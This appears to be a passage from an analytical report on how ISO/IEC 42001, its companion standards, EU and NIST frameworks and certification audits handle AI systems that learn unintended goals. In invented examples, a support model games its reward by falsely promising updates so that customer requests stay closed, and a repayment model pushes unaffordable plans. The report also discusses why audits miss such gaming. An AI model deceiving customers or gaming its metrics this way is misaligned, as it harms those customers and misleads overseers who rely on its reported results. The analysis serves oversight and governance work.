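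ISO/IEC 23894, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2023), is SC 42's guide to AI risk and adopts the ISO 31000 definition of risk. An organization that uses the guide alongside ISO/IEC 42001 therefore works with both definitions. A note in the guide states that standards define risk in significantly different ways and that this often causes confusion. The main contrast it draws is with safety standards, in which risk covers only potential negative outcomes.

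ISO/IEC 42001 lets the organization choose its definition of risk. Under a note to clause 6.1.1, the organization's role is to "first adopt a vision of risk adapted to its context". The note also mentions the definition in ISO/IEC Guide 51, which deals with safety. A hospital that adopts the safety definition starts its assessment from harm to patients. If it uses the ISO 31000 definition instead, it starts from its own objectives and may miss harms that don't affect them.

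### What clause 6.1.2 asks for

Clause 6.1.2 brings objectives back into the assessment, whichever definition the organization prefers. It requires a process that is aligned with the AI policy and AI objectives and that gives consistent, valid and comparable results when repeated. The process has to:

1. identify risks that "aid or prevent achieving its AI objectives" (item c);
2. assess the consequences for the organization, individuals and societies if "the identified risks" materialized (item d);
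3. assess how likely these risks are, where applicable, and determine their level (also item d);
4. compare the results with the organization's risk criteria and decide which risks to treat first (item e).

Consequences for people therefore come up at the second step, and only for risks that the organization identified at the first.

A hypothetical energy supplier uses a language model to arrange repayment plans with customers who have fallen behind on their bills. The supplier wants plans that people can afford, but it has never made affordability an AI objective. Its engineers reward the model whenever a customer agrees to a plan. The model learns to get agreement, whether or not the customer can afford the instalments. After a year and 10,000 conversations, the supplier has met all three of its AI objectives:

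| AI objective | Result |
|---|---|
| At least 70 per cent of customers agree to a plan | 78 per cent |
| No more than 5 complaints per 1,000 conversations | 3 |
| Agreement rates differ by at most 3 percentage points between age groups | 1 point |

Of the 7,800 households with a plan, 1,200 keep up the payments only by leaving the heating off or borrowing elsewhere at high interest. Few of them complain, because most blame themselves.

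### The step at which the harm drops out

The assessment misses these 1,200 households at item c. An assessor who asks what could prevent each of the three objectives will think of outages, confusing messages or a bias against older customers, but not of unaffordable plans, which don't prevent any of the three. Item d covers consequences for individuals and would have revealed the harm, but it applies only to risks already on the list.

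Item c, read literally, is better than this because it also covers risks that "aid" an objective. The model's tendency to press for agreement helps the supplier reach 78 per cent, and the standard counts positive deviations as risks too. On this reading, the supplier should identify the tendency and then assess its effect on customers. But few people are likely to read the clause this way, because "risk" in ordinary English doesn't mean something helpful, and a company that has just beaten its target has little reason to look for risks in its success.

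Some harmful tendencies fall outside even the literal reading. Suppose the model also steers customers towards paying by credit card, because most of its training conversations ended that way. Customers then pay interest to the card company, but the supplier's agreement rate, complaints and age gap stay the same, so the tendency neither aids nor prevents achieving an AI objective.

The supplier's auditor might object that item c sets only a minimum. It doesn't forbid the organization from identifying other risks, and clause 6.1.1 requires the organization to determine which risks it must address to "prevent or reduce undesired effects", with no mention of objectives. The auditor could therefore reasonably ask about customers who can't afford their plans. But clause 6.1.1 doesn't specify who has to find an effect undesired. The supplier also sets its own risk criteria, and under clause 6.1.3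 its designated management accepts whatever risk remains after treatment, a decision in which the clause gives customers no say.

Under item c, an organization with fewer AI objectives also has fewer risks to identify. If the supplier dropped its objective on age groups, item c would no longer lead it to look for age bias. Clause 6.2 limits this somewhat by requiring objectives to take applicable requirements into account, so the supplier may have to keep the age objective because of discrimination law.

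### How the impact assessment can bring it back

The impact assessment under clause 6.1.4 starts from the system and the people it affects, so it doesn't depend on which objectives the supplier chose. An assessor would ask what could happen to low-income customers who agree to a plan, and one obvious answer is that they can't afford it. The supplier must consider this finding in its risk assessment.

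A note to clause 6.1.2 suggests using the impact assessment's result when assessing consequences under item d, but by then the unaffordable plans are no longer on the list. The requirement in clause 6.1.4 refers to the risk assessment as a whole, so the supplier can also use the result earlier, to identify risks under item c.

The most dependable way to do this is to add a fourth AI objective, such as that at least 95 per cent of plans leave the customer enough money for rent, food and heating. A tendency to seek agreement whatever the consequences would then prevent the supplier from meeting an AI objective, so item c would cover it on any reading. The supplier doesn't need proof that the model has this tendency first. If it thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the model has learned it, and that 1,200 households would suffer if so, the expected number of households harmed is 400, which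 is too many to ignore by most criteria.

None of this is certain to happen, because the supplier only has to "consider" the results. It could consider the unaffordable plans and decide that they are irrelevant to its objectives. The impact assessment also depends on what the assessor can imagine. Someone who asks about low incomes will probably think of unaffordable instalments, but may well overlook credit cards.

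Doing the impact assessment before setting AI objectives would help. The introduction to ISO/IEC 42001 states that the order of its requirements does not imply the order in which organizations implement them. If the supplier had thought about its customers first, it would have been more likely to make affordability one of its objectives.

### The eleven objectives in Annex C

Annex C could also have prompted the supplier to add the missing objective. It lists eleven potential objectives: accountability, AI expertise, availability and quality of training and test data, environmental impact, fairness, maintainability, privacy, robustness, safety, security, and transparency and explainability. The list is optional and not exhaustive.

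Most of the entries don't read like results to be achieved. The one on fairness says that inappropriate automated decision-making can be unfair, and the one on environmental impact says that AI can affect the environment positively and negatively. The organization has to decide for itself what it wants to achieve under each heading.

Safety would have been the most useful entry in the annex for the supplier. The annex describes it as the expectation that a system will not, under defined conditions, endanger "human life, health, property or the environment". A winter without heating endangers health, so if the supplier had adopted safety as an AI objective and applied it to customers' homes, item c would have covered the unaffordable plans.

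According to the annex, robustness concerns whether a system performs comparably on new data and on its training data. A robustness test can reveal goal misgeneralization, as in the CoinRun agent, provided that the new levels have the coin in a different place. But it may miss specification gaming, which can carry over to new data. The supplier's model would pass because it is as good at getting agreement from new customers as from those in its training conversations.

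The annex adds that evaluating AI systems provides evidence that the organization is assessing them against its objectives. The supplier's three good results provide such evidence.

### The seven risk sources

The second list in Annex C gives seven sources of risk. None mentions the training objective or what a model learns from it, but several could cover the supplier's case if read broadly.

| Risk source | What the annex mentions | Does it fit the supplier's model? |
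|---|---|---|
| Complexity of environment (C.3.1) | Uncertain performance in a broad range of situations, such as driving | Hardly, because the measured performance is good |
| Lack of transparency and explainability (C.3.2) | Being unable to give interested parties appropriate information | Partly, because nobody can tell customers what the model tends towards |
| Level of automation (C.3.3) | Effects on safety, fairness or security | As something that makes the harm worse |
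| Machine learning (C.3.4) | The quality of data and the process of collecting them | No, because the fault is in the reward |
| System hardware (C.3.5) | Defective components, or moving trained models between systems | No |
| System life cycle (C.3.6) | Flaws in design, inadequate deployment, lack of maintenance | Yes, as a flaw in design |
| Technology readiness (C.3.7) | Unknown limitations, performance drift, complacency | Partly |

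The entry on machine learning states that the quality of data and the process used to collect them can affect objectives such as safety and robustness, and it gives data poisoning as an example. This covers part of what went wrong in CoinRun, where the coin was at the right-hand end of every training level, but not the problem in CoastRunners, where the agent got points for hitting targets, which better data would not have changed.

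The entry covers more when the reward comes from data, as it does with a reward model. If hurried raters preferred answers that merely looked careful, their ratings were poor-quality data. An assessor who knew how this kind of training works could record the problem under C.3.4, but one who didn't would probably check only the customer records.

The level of automation affects how much damage a wrong goal does. If an employee had to approve every repayment plan, some of the unaffordable ones would never reach a customer, but the model would still propose them.

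"Flaws in design", listed under system life cycle issues, is the best fit. Choosing a reward is a design decision, and choosing one that ignores affordability is a design flaw. The heading fits partly because it is so broad. According to the entry, sources of risk can appear over the entire life cycle, so almost any failure could go there. An assessor who already suspects the reward can record that suspicion under this heading, but nothing in the entry would lead an assessor to suspect the reward in the first place.

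Technology readiness covers "unknown factors" in less mature technology. Nobody can reliably determine a large model's goal, and an organization could reasonably record that as an unknown factor. But the entry's examples are system limitations, boundary conditions and performance drift, which would lead an assessor to look for places where the system stops performing, and the supplier's model never stopped performing.

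### Rewards and specifications in the related guidance

Annex C refers readers to ISO/IEC 23894 for more detail on its lists of objectives and risk sources. That guide's own annexes on these topics take up six pages, compared with three in ISO/IEC 42001. The free preview ends at clause 5.4.1, before both annexes, so it doesn't show whether they mention rewards or misspecified objectives.

The clauses in the preview don't mention rewards, but one table entry states that machine learning often relies on "the set of data appropriate to fulfil its objectives". Grammatically, these objectives belong to machine learning, whereas in ISO/IEC 42001 objectives always belong to people. The entry recommends asking stakeholders about risks in how the organization collects, processes and uses data, but not about whether the objectives are the right ones.

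A more promising entry in the same table recommends that organizations consider previously unknown risks and keep up with new findings in AI research. A supplier that followed this advice would soon come across specification gaming, and could then ask what its own model had learned from being rewarded for agreement.

ISO/IEC TR 24028 never mentions a reward or a loss function, or discusses misspecified training objectives. It comes closest in clause 8.7, on specifying AI systems, which attributes most product failures to the specification phase. The clause explains that the finished system can differ from the ideal specification because the person building it has to interpret the written one. Machine learning adds further mismatches because training derives the "concepts" that make up the final algorithm from data. This fairly describes how a model can end up with something nobody specified,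 although it leaves out the reward. The clause recommends writing requirements that people can verify and testing the product against them, much as the energy supplier did with its three objectives.

The report also lists "improper specification" as a control objective, along with new security threats and sources of bias. In ISO/IEC 42001 a control objective is an aim, but in the Bureau of Indian Standards text of TR 24028, control objectives "typically correspond to vulnerabilities, pitfalls or anticipated threats". A risk manager using both documents would find the same term used for an organization's aims and for the problems it wants to avoid.

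Clause 9.10.5 describes experiments in which participants watch a robot, infer its goals and predict what it will do next. The better they do, the more predictable the robot is. But people who watched the CoinRun agent on its training levels would have wrongly inferred that its goal was to reach the coin, and their predictions would still have been right every time. The clause also recommends testing a system in many combinations of conditions, which would have been more likely to reveal the mistake.

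A third document, ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), covers the properties of AI systems and related risk factors in clause 8. Any ISO/IEC guidance on misspecified rewards could well be there, and the subject's absence from TR 24028 is no evidence either way. Anyone claiming that ISO and IEC's guidance ignores the problem would need to check that clause first. A user of ISO/IEC 42001 might not think to look, however, because TR 5469 came out a month after the standard, and the bibliography in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition lists neither TR 5469 nor TR 24028.

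## What would an audit show if a system learned the wrong goal?

An audit would probably find nothing wrong unless the organization had already gathered evidence beyond its usual measurements. In an invented example, a company sells home internet connections and uses a language model to answer customers' support requests. Its AI objective is "at least 85 per cent of support requests resolved". Its written procedure counts a request as resolved if the model closes it and the customer doesn't reopen it within seven days. The engineers trained the model by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for each request that met this test and 0 for any other.

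In one quarter the model handled 1,000 requests, and 900 of them met the test. The head of customer service had her staff phone 200 of these customers, chosen at random, three weeks after their requests. Only 130 said their problem was solved.

### Why 90 per cent and 65 per cent are both correct

The 90 per cent is the share of requests that stayed closed for a week, and the 65 per cent is the share of problems that went away. Chance doesn't explain the gap, since a random sample of this size puts the true share of solved problems between about 59 and 71 per cent. The calls gave these results:

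| | Problem solved | Problem not solved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met the seven-day test | 125 | 55 | 180 |
| Did not meet it | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 130 | 70 | 200 |

If the sample is representative, the company has counted about 275 of the 1,000 requests as resolved although the customer still had the problem.

The average reward J depends on three quantities. Let s be the share of problems that the model solves, q₁ the chance that a solved request passes the seven-day test, and q₀ the chance that an unsolved one does:

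$$J=s\,q_1+(1-s)\,q_0=0.65\times\frac{125}{130}+0.35\times\frac{55}{70}=0.90$$

Training can raise J by getting the model to solve more problems, which raises s, or to keep more dissatisfied customers quiet for a week, which raises q₀. This model learned to keep customers quiet. When it can't find a fault, it tells the customer that an automatic update will fix the problem within ten days, and closes the request. By the time the customer finds out the update hasn't helped, the seven days are over. The customer's next message counts as a new request, which the model can close in the same way.

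An honest model might solve just as many problems and tell the other customers it couldn't help. Most of them would reopen their requests. If only one in five of those requests stayed closed, J would fall to about 0.70, so training favours the misleading model. This is specification gaming, and the company's objective doesn't counteract it, because the honest model would miss the 85 per cent target.

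The energy supplier that arranged unaffordable repayment plans had left out an objective. This company has a sensible objective but measures it with the same test it uses for the reward. The 90 per cent in the manager's report and the average reward of 0.90 in the engineers' log are therefore the same measurement, so one does not corroborate the other. Any trick that raises the reward raises the reported result by the same amount.

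### What the auditors would find in the files

Sigman (2025), in *ISO 42001*, describes the usual course of a certification audit from his experience at Schellman, a certification body. Stage 1 typically takes one or two days and deals mainly with the design of the management system and its documents. Stage 2 takes about one to three weeks, in which auditors interview staff, observe processes and collect evidence that the system works in practice. At the invented company they would see records like these:

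| Record | What it contains | Would it conform? |
|---|---|---|
| AI objective (6.2) | A measurable target, in writing, with a plan and a person in charge | Yes |
| Measurement procedure (9.1) | The seven-day test | Yes, unless somebody questions its validity |
| Quarterly result (9.1) | 90 per cent | Yes |
| Risk assessment (8.2) | Outages, leaks of personal data, wrong answers | Yes |
| Impact assessment (8.4) | Effects on customers who need the connection for work or a medical alarm | Yes |
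| Design record (A.6.2.3) | The type of model, the training data and perhaps the reward | Yes, with or without the reward |
| Test results (A.6.2.4) | At least 85 per cent on held-out requests | Yes |
| Management review (9.3) | Target exceeded, no nonconformities | Yes |
| Telephone follow-up | 65 per cent | It depends on what the company did next |

ISO/IEC 42001 does not require the company to phone its customers. Without the calls, the last row would not exist, and every remaining record would conform. The guidance also supports the choice of measure. In the text that the Bureau of Indian Standards reproduces, B.6.2.6 lists "success rates in resolving problems" among possible performance criteria but gives no advice on how to tell whether a problem has been resolved.

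If the auditors read the conversations for 20 of the requests that met the test, they could expect about six to involve unsolved problems. But each of those six would end with a polite explanation and a promised update, and only the customer would know that the update had changed nothing. An auditor who knew about routers might wonder why the same update had been promised for so many different faults.

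### What would make the finding a nonconformity?

Clause 10.2 sets out what an organization must do about a nonconformity, or unfulfilled requirement. Auditors deciding whether there is one must follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006, which added requirements for AI in July 2025. The *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's National Accreditation Board for Certification Bodies (NABCB), which assesses certifiers, prints both sets of rules together. Under these rules, auditors must record each nonconformity against a specific requirement and identify the evidence for it. The 65 per cent is evidence, but auditors must also identify a requirement that the company has failed to meet.

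Missing the objective may not be a nonconformity. Clause 6.2 requires the company to set objectives, monitor them and plan how to achieve them, but doesn't require it to meet them. Clause 5.1 does require top management to ensure that the management system achieves its intended results, and an auditor could argue that these include resolved requests. The company would reply that it achieved 90 per cent as measured by its own written procedure. That reply has some force, because audit criteria include the company's own documented processes as well as the standard.

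The auditors have a better case under clause 9.1, which requires the organization to determine methods of measurement and evaluation, as applicable, "to ensure valid results". Before the telephone calls, an auditor could only have suspected that the seven-day test was not a valid measure of resolved requests. The company can hardly maintain that it is valid once the calls have shown that about 31 per cent of the requests that pass it are unresolved.

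The matter would be simpler still if the company's own procedure required staff to report any customer survey result below 80 per cent to the management review, and nobody had reported this one. The auditors would then have a clear nonconformity without needing to discuss what "resolved" means.

If they record the nonconformity under clause 9.1, the company has to respond under clause 10.2:

1. **Correct it and deal with the consequences.** The company withdraws the 90 per cent figure and contacts customers who are still waiting for the update.
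2. **Determine the causes.** It finds out why the test and the customers' answers differ.
3. **Look for similar cases.** Its billing assistant, for instance, may have the same reward.
4. **Act, and review whether the action worked.** If necessary, it also changes the management system.

It must keep evidence of the nonconformity, of what it did and of the results.

The company is most likely to discover the learned goal at the second step, but it could stop looking too early. It could decide that the cause was a lenient definition of "resolved", introduce a monthly survey and leave the model alone. This would correct the nonconformity, which concerned the measurement, and make the reported figure accurate, but the model would still tell people to wait ten days. A more curious team would ask why so many dissatisfied customers stayed quiet, find the promised updates, and trace them to the reward.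 It would still need to choose a new reward carefully, because a model rewarded for good survey answers might learn to coax customers into giving them.

Under the rules in the NABCB checklist, auditors must not suggest the cause of a nonconformity or its solution, to protect their impartiality. ISO/IEC 42006 also bars certifiers from recommending specific solutions for a client's AI systems. Auditors must still review the causes that the company identifies and decide whether they are acceptable, so they could send back an analysis that explained too little. If they graded the nonconformity as major, the certifier would have to verify the correction before granting a certificate, but it could accept a plan for correcting a minor one.

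### A sound reward and a new group of customers

Now suppose the company has repaired both the measure and the reward. A request counts as resolved, and earns the model a reward, only if an accurate remote test two weeks later shows that the fault is gone and that everything else connected to the router still works. The company retrains the model, which now actually solves 900 of 1,000 problems, mostly by talking customers through a factory reset of the router.

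Then the company starts selling to small shops. A shop's router holds the settings for its card terminals, and a factory reset erases them. The model guides shopkeepers through the reset as competently as before, but only 30 per cent of their requests pass the test.

The reward is correct here, because it would give the failures a 0. But every customer in the training data was a household, and for households, aiming to restore factory settings earned the model the same reward as aiming to fix the reported fault. If restoring factory settings counts as a goal, this is goal misgeneralization.

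The company's measure now contains the evidence, but the average can hide it. If shops send a share h of all requests, the overall rate is:

$$0.90(1-h)+0.30h=0.90-0.60h$$

The overall resolution rate stays at or above 85 per cent until shops send more than a twelfth of the requests. With 1,000 requests from households and 50 from shops, the company resolves 915 of 1,050, or 87 per cent. It meets its objective even though 35 of the 50 requests from shops go unresolved. With 200 requests from shops, the rate would fall to 80 per cent and the manager would notice. Splitting the results by type of customer would reveal the problem much earlier.

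The auditors would also have an easier time here because clauses 8.2 and 8.4 require new risk and impact assessments when a company proposes a significant change, and selling to shops is surely such a change. If the company can't produce assessments from around the launch, the auditors can record a nonconformity without knowing what the model learned. If the company did the assessments but nobody thought of card terminals, the records conform.

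Event logs could also help. B.6.2.8 recommends using them to detect performance outside the system's intended operating conditions, and a log that recorded the type of customer would make the pattern easy to find. A cause analysis would then have a good chance of tracing the failures to the model, because they have an obvious feature in common. Adding shops to the training data, the natural remedy, would probably change what the model has learned as well as how the company measures it.

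### What ISO/IEC 42006 requires of auditors

The NABCB checklist requires each auditor to have worked full-time for at least four years in data protection or information technology, and for at least one year with AI systems. The standard also requires 24 hours of training, and recent experience of either ten audit days or three management system audits. An audit team leader must normally have taken part in three ISO/IEC 42001 audits, but three information security audits are accepted instead for up to two years after the year of publication.

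Every member of the audit team must know the concepts and terminology of ISO/IEC 22989, which doesn't define "goal". The team as a whole must also know about algorithms and machine learning, which should be enough to understand a reward if someone shows it to them. But the competences in the NABCB checklist don't specifically include judging a reward or testing for a learned goal, and an auditor could have spent the required year with AI systems on something else.

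The team must be able to trace signs of incidents that seriously affect people back to "the appropriate elements of the AIMS" (the AI management system). For the shops, this could mean tracing the lost card payments to a risk assessment that nobody repeated. The tracing can therefore end at the management system, although preventing the next incident would also require examining the model.

ISO/IEC 42006 requires the certifier to ask before the audit whether the client will withhold any confidential material, such as source code or raw data. If the certifier can't audit adequately without the material, it must tell the client that the audit can't take place until the client grants access. The auditors may therefore be able to see how the reward works. No provision calls for them to compare it with the measurement procedure, though doing so would take a few minutes and little technical skill,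 and would show that the company uses the seven-day test for both.

Auditors do have a reason to check what the reported result measures. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, an audit determines whether the client can reasonably expect to achieve its objectives. ISO/IEC 42006 adds "determining that the established AIMS objectives have been achieved", which goes further than clause 6.2. The invented company achieved its objective if "resolved" means closed for seven days, but missed it by 20 points if the word means what customers would take it to mean. An auditor who takes this task seriously has to ask which meaning applies.

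Later evidence can also reach the auditors through the annual surveillance audits, which cover complaint handling and progress towards objectives. Sigman describes these as shorter reviews that concentrate on clauses 8 to 10 and a sample of the Annex A controls. Customers can also complain directly to the certifier, which must then consider how effective the management system is and may carry out an audit at short notice. If the 275 people still waiting for an update knew this, complaints from a few of them might do more than another document review.

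### What the certificate covers

A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 covers a management system within a stated scope. If the invented company limits the scope to support for households, as it might, it must not imply that the certificate also applies to shops. The company can't choose the scope freely, because the certifier must make sure it includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. The certificate must identify the version of the statement of applicability it is based on, so a buyer can ask for that document and check which controls the company adopted.

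The certificate must also state that it doesn't authorize the labelling of products, processes or services. The company may advertise its certified management system but may not put a certification mark on the chat window. The introduction to ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025) explains that marks of conformity for AI products belong to a separate kind of scheme, under ISO/IEC 17065. Such a scheme can use the management system certificate to avoid testing the same things twice.

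Companies' announcements can blur this distinction. Bell (2025), in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Achieves ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification*, writes that Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat have attained the certification. Naming the products helps customers identify the certification's scope, but a reader could easily conclude that the products themselves had passed a test. ServiceNow, a business software company, explains the limits of its certification's scope in a footnote to its announcement.

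### A certified developer that studies learned goals

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and publishes research on learned goals. It announced on 13 January 2025 that Schellman had certified its AI management system (Anthropic, 2025). ISO/IEC 42006, which sets rules on audit competence and method, came out six months later, so the original audit predates the published version of those rules.

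According to the announcement, the certification independently validates that Anthropic has implemented a framework to identify, assess and mitigate risks. The listed elements of the framework include testing and monitoring "to verify systems behave as intended". This is a claim that the tests exist, and a model could still have tendencies that they miss.

The announcement doesn't give the certification's exact scope and refers readers to the company's Trust Center for the certificate. Anthropic lists ISO/IEC 42001 among its credentials on a help page about commercial products, such as Claude for Work and its API, and sends users of its consumer products to another page. This doesn't establish that the certificate excludes those products. The Cloud Security Alliance's public *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) includes the certification but doesn't give its scope either.

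Anthropic's research includes the 2025 work by MacDiarmid and colleagues on models that learned to cheat on programming tasks and then misbehaved in unrelated situations. The company's certification announcement lists "active research into AI safety and robustness" among the existing work that the certification builds on. A certifier could reasonably have asked how such findings enter the company's risk assessment, but the announcement doesn't say whether Schellman asked this or examined any of the research.

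## How do other frameworks separate the two kinds of objective?

Most other frameworks separate an organization's objectives from a system's objectives more than ISO/IEC 42001 does, but few of them address the goals a system learns. The European Commission's guidelines on the definition of an AI system describe learned goals most clearly, although they are used only to decide which systems the law covers. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further in practice because it has developers look for unwanted tendencies in their models.

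### Why the OECD dropped "human-defined"

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an organization of mostly wealthy countries, first defined an AI system in its 2019 Recommendation on AI as one that produces outputs "for a given set of human-defined objectives". ISO/IEC 22989 still uses this phrase. In November 2023 the OECD's member countries replaced it with "explicit or implicit objectives". ISO/IEC 42001 came out a month later and still relied on the older wording.

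According to the OECD's explanatory memorandum (2024), the revision was meant to support the Recommendation's "continued relevance and technical soundness". The technical difficulty was that many systems have no objective that a person wrote down. One of the memorandum's examples is a driving system that is programmed to stop at red lights but not given the aim behind that rule, such as avoiding accidents. A language model picks up its objective partly from the text it learns to imitate. A recommender system that gradually learns each user's preferences may have an objective that nobody fully knows in advance.

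These cases differ. Somebody wanted the car to avoid accidents but left the aim unstated, so avoiding accidents is an ordinary system objective. The recommender comes closer to having a learned goal, because its objective takes shape as it runs. The memorandum also states that a system's objectives always trace back to a person who started its development, while allowing that some systems develop sub-objectives of their own. The CoinRun agent's goal traces back to people only in the sense that they built the levels and ran the training, since nobody wanted the agent to run to the wall. The OECD's definition can therefore include learned goals, but it doesn't distinguish them from unstated human aims.

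### Objectives and intended purpose in the EU AI Act

Article 3(1) of the EU's AI Act adopts the OECD's phrase, defining an AI system as one that infers how to generate outputs "for explicit or implicit objectives". The European Commission issued guidelines on this definition in February 2025, and the July version is *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

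In the guidelines, explicit objectives are stated goals that the developer encodes directly, such as optimizing a cost function or a cumulative reward. These are training objectives, like the bank's average loss L(θ) or the expected return J(θ). Implicit objectives are goals that are not stated but "may be deduced from the behaviour or underlying assumptions of the system". They may arise from the training data or from the system's interaction with its environment.

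That is almost a description of a learned goal. Under the guidelines, a system can have a goal that nobody stated, the goal can come from training, and people may have to infer it from what the system does. ISO/IEC 42001 contains none of these ideas.

The European Commission's guidelines separate a system's objectives from its intended purpose, following recital 12 of the Act, which notes that the two may differ. They treat objectives as internal to the system and the intended purpose as external, meaning the use that the provider has in mind. A company's virtual assistant might have the objective of answering questions about a set of documents accurately and with few failures, while its intended purpose is to help a particular department with its work. Whether it serves that purpose also depends on the documents, the instructions for use and how well the assistant fits into the department's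 routine.

The example makes the definition a little less clear. Accuracy and a low failure rate are what the company wants from the assistant, so they are a system objective, neither a formula nor something an observer has deduced from behaviour. Within two paragraphs, "objective" has been used for the system objective, the training objective and the learned goal. The hospital with the summarizing model could use the guidelines to explain that all three differ from the intended purpose of helping doctors treat patients. It would have more trouble explaining that the model's tendency to look thorough conflicts with the hospital's wish for accuracy, because both would be objectives of the system.

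The phrase "deduced from the behaviour" also makes the task sound easier than it is, because anyone who deduced the CoinRun agent's goal from its behaviour in the training levels would have got it wrong.

The guidelines are meant to help decide whether the Act applies, and for that it is enough that a system has objectives of some sort. Nobody has to identify those objectives. The word "implicit" prevents a provider from arguing that its product isn't an AI system because no one wrote an objective down, but it doesn't require the provider to investigate what the product has learned.

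### The European quality management standard

Article 17 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have a quality management system. *Interplay of ISMS and AIMS in context of the EU AI Act* (Pötsch, 2024) reports a finding by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, that ISO/IEC 42001 and two companion standards are globally recognized but do not directly address specific requirements of the Act. The analysis dates from 2023, and ISO/IEC 42001 was not published until that December, so the Centre probably assessed a draft. Pötsch still considers the standard a good foundation and proposes that Germany's Federal Office for Information Security build a national standard on it.

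CEN and its electrotechnical counterpart CENELEC wrote a separate European standard instead, known in draft as prEN 18286. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July 2026 as the first standard supporting the Act. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026), it has been a harmonized standard since 14 October 2026. A provider that follows a harmonized standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces an amendment, in force since 27 July 2026, that postpones the obligations for high-risk systems.

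CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), a draft released for comment, borrows a good deal from ISO/IEC 42001. Its notes mark the clauses on leadership, policy and objectives as modified versions of those in the international standard. The definitions differ more than the clauses do. CEN and CENELEC may have changed some of this wording before publication.

| Term or rule | ISO/IEC 42001 | October 2025 draft of EN 18286 |
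|---|---|---|
| The organization's objectives | "AI objective", without an entry of its own | "Quality objective", with its own entry |
| The system's objectives | "Human-defined", through ISO/IEC 22989 | "Explicit or implicit", from the AI Act |
| Performance | One entry, with a note that context makes the sense clear | Two entries, one for the management system and one for the AI system |
| Requirement | Stated, generally implied or obligatory | Stated and obligatory |
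| Risk | "Effect of uncertainty" | The probability of harm combined with its severity |
| Changes that call for a new look at impacts or risks | For the impact assessment, significant changes that somebody proposes | Planned and unintended changes |

A quality objective is a "measurable goal" that the provider sets to keep meeting regulatory requirements. The term avoids the ambiguity of "AI objective", so the draft can use "objectives" alone for the system, as the Act does, and readers can tell the two apart without a note. The one exception is the clause that lists requirements for "each AI system's quality objective", because that phrase, read alone, could refer to something the system is pursuing.

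The two entries for performance are a better solution than SC 42's appeal to context. For an AI system, performance means its ability to achieve its intended purpose, which is the definition in the Act. Consider the internet company whose support model closed 90 per cent of requests while solving about 65 per cent of customers' problems. If the company's own materials present the model as a way to get connections repaired, then 65 per cent is the better measure of its performance, whatever reward it earned in training. (Customer support is unlikely to count as high-risk, so the company might never have to apply the standard.)

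The European draft defines risk by harm. Under it, the energy supplier would start from possible harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and a note extends harm to economic damage. Whether the supplier considered the 1,200 households it had overlooked would no longer depend on which objectives it chose.

The draft narrows the definition of a requirement by removing "generally implied". The drawback is that the hospital's unstated expectation that its X-ray model respond to lungs would no longer count as a requirement.

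Validation makes up for part of this. The draft defines it as verification in which the specified requirements "are adequate for an intended purpose". At the internet company, someone would have to ask whether "stays closed for seven days" is an adequate requirement for a system meant to solve problems. This is a good defence against specification gaming, but it works less well against goal misgeneralization, because the requirements can be adequate and the model can meet them in every test the provider thought to run.

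The rule on unintended changes requires the provider to have procedures for identifying and reviewing modifications to a system, even those nobody meant to make. It would cover the drift in the news app's recommender but not the CoinRun agent, which never changed after training.

The October 2025 draft includes implicit objectives through the Act's definition but makes no further use of them. No clause requires the provider to identify them, and the clauses on design and development don't mention a loss or a reward. The closest wording is in the definition of a machine learning algorithm, taken from ISO/IEC 22989, which refers to determining a model's parameters from data "according to given criteria". Those criteria include the training objective, but the draft doesn't require anyone to record them.

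### NIST's framework and its crosswalk to ISO/IEC 42001

The main guidance in the United States is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. It is voluntary and consists of outcomes grouped under four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. NIST also published a crosswalk that matches these outcomes to passages in the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. Five of the outcomes relate to objectives and learned goals.

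| Outcome | What it calls for | Matching passages in ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| Map 1.3 | Documenting the organization's mission and its goals for AI technology | 4.1, 5.2, 6.2 and others |
| Map 1.6 | Eliciting system requirements, such as respect for users' privacy | B.5.4, B.5.5, B.6.2.2 |
| Manage 1.1 | Determining whether the system achieves its "intended purposes and stated objectives" | B.6.2.4, B.9.3, B.9.4 and others |
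| Measure 2.5 | Documenting how far results generalize beyond the conditions of development | B.6.2.4, B.6.2.5, B.6.2.7, B.8.2 |
| Measure 3.1 | Tracking unanticipated and emergent risks, using intended and actual performance | 4.4, 8.2, 8.4 |

NIST gives each kind of objective its own outcome. Map 1.3 covers the organization's goals, and the crosswalk matches it to clause 6.2 on AI objectives. Manage 1.1 covers the system's stated objectives, and the crosswalk matches it to passages in Annex B on subjects such as verification and intended use, but not to clause 6.2. Compiling the crosswalk required working out what each passage was for, so these matches support the reading that an AI objective in ISO/IEC 42001 belongs to the organization.

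Manage 1.1 also ties the answer to a decision, because the organization has to determine whether to proceed with development or deployment. But it covers only "stated" objectives, so a model that met all of them while tending towards something else would pass.

Measure 2.5 is more useful for learned goals, although it doesn't mention them. Before release, the developers of the CoinRun agent would have had to write something like "trained only on levels with the coin at the right-hand end". The internet company would have written that all its training data came from households, and might then have reconsidered offering the model to shops. These statements describe the conditions under which a wrong goal could have stayed hidden, although they don't identify one, and a developer can write them without any means of inspecting the model. The crosswalk matches Measure 2.5 to guidance on verification,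 deployment and documentation. The match shows that the passages cover related subjects, but an organization could follow the guidance in ISO/IEC 42001 without documenting limits of this kind.

### Tracking a risk that nobody can measure

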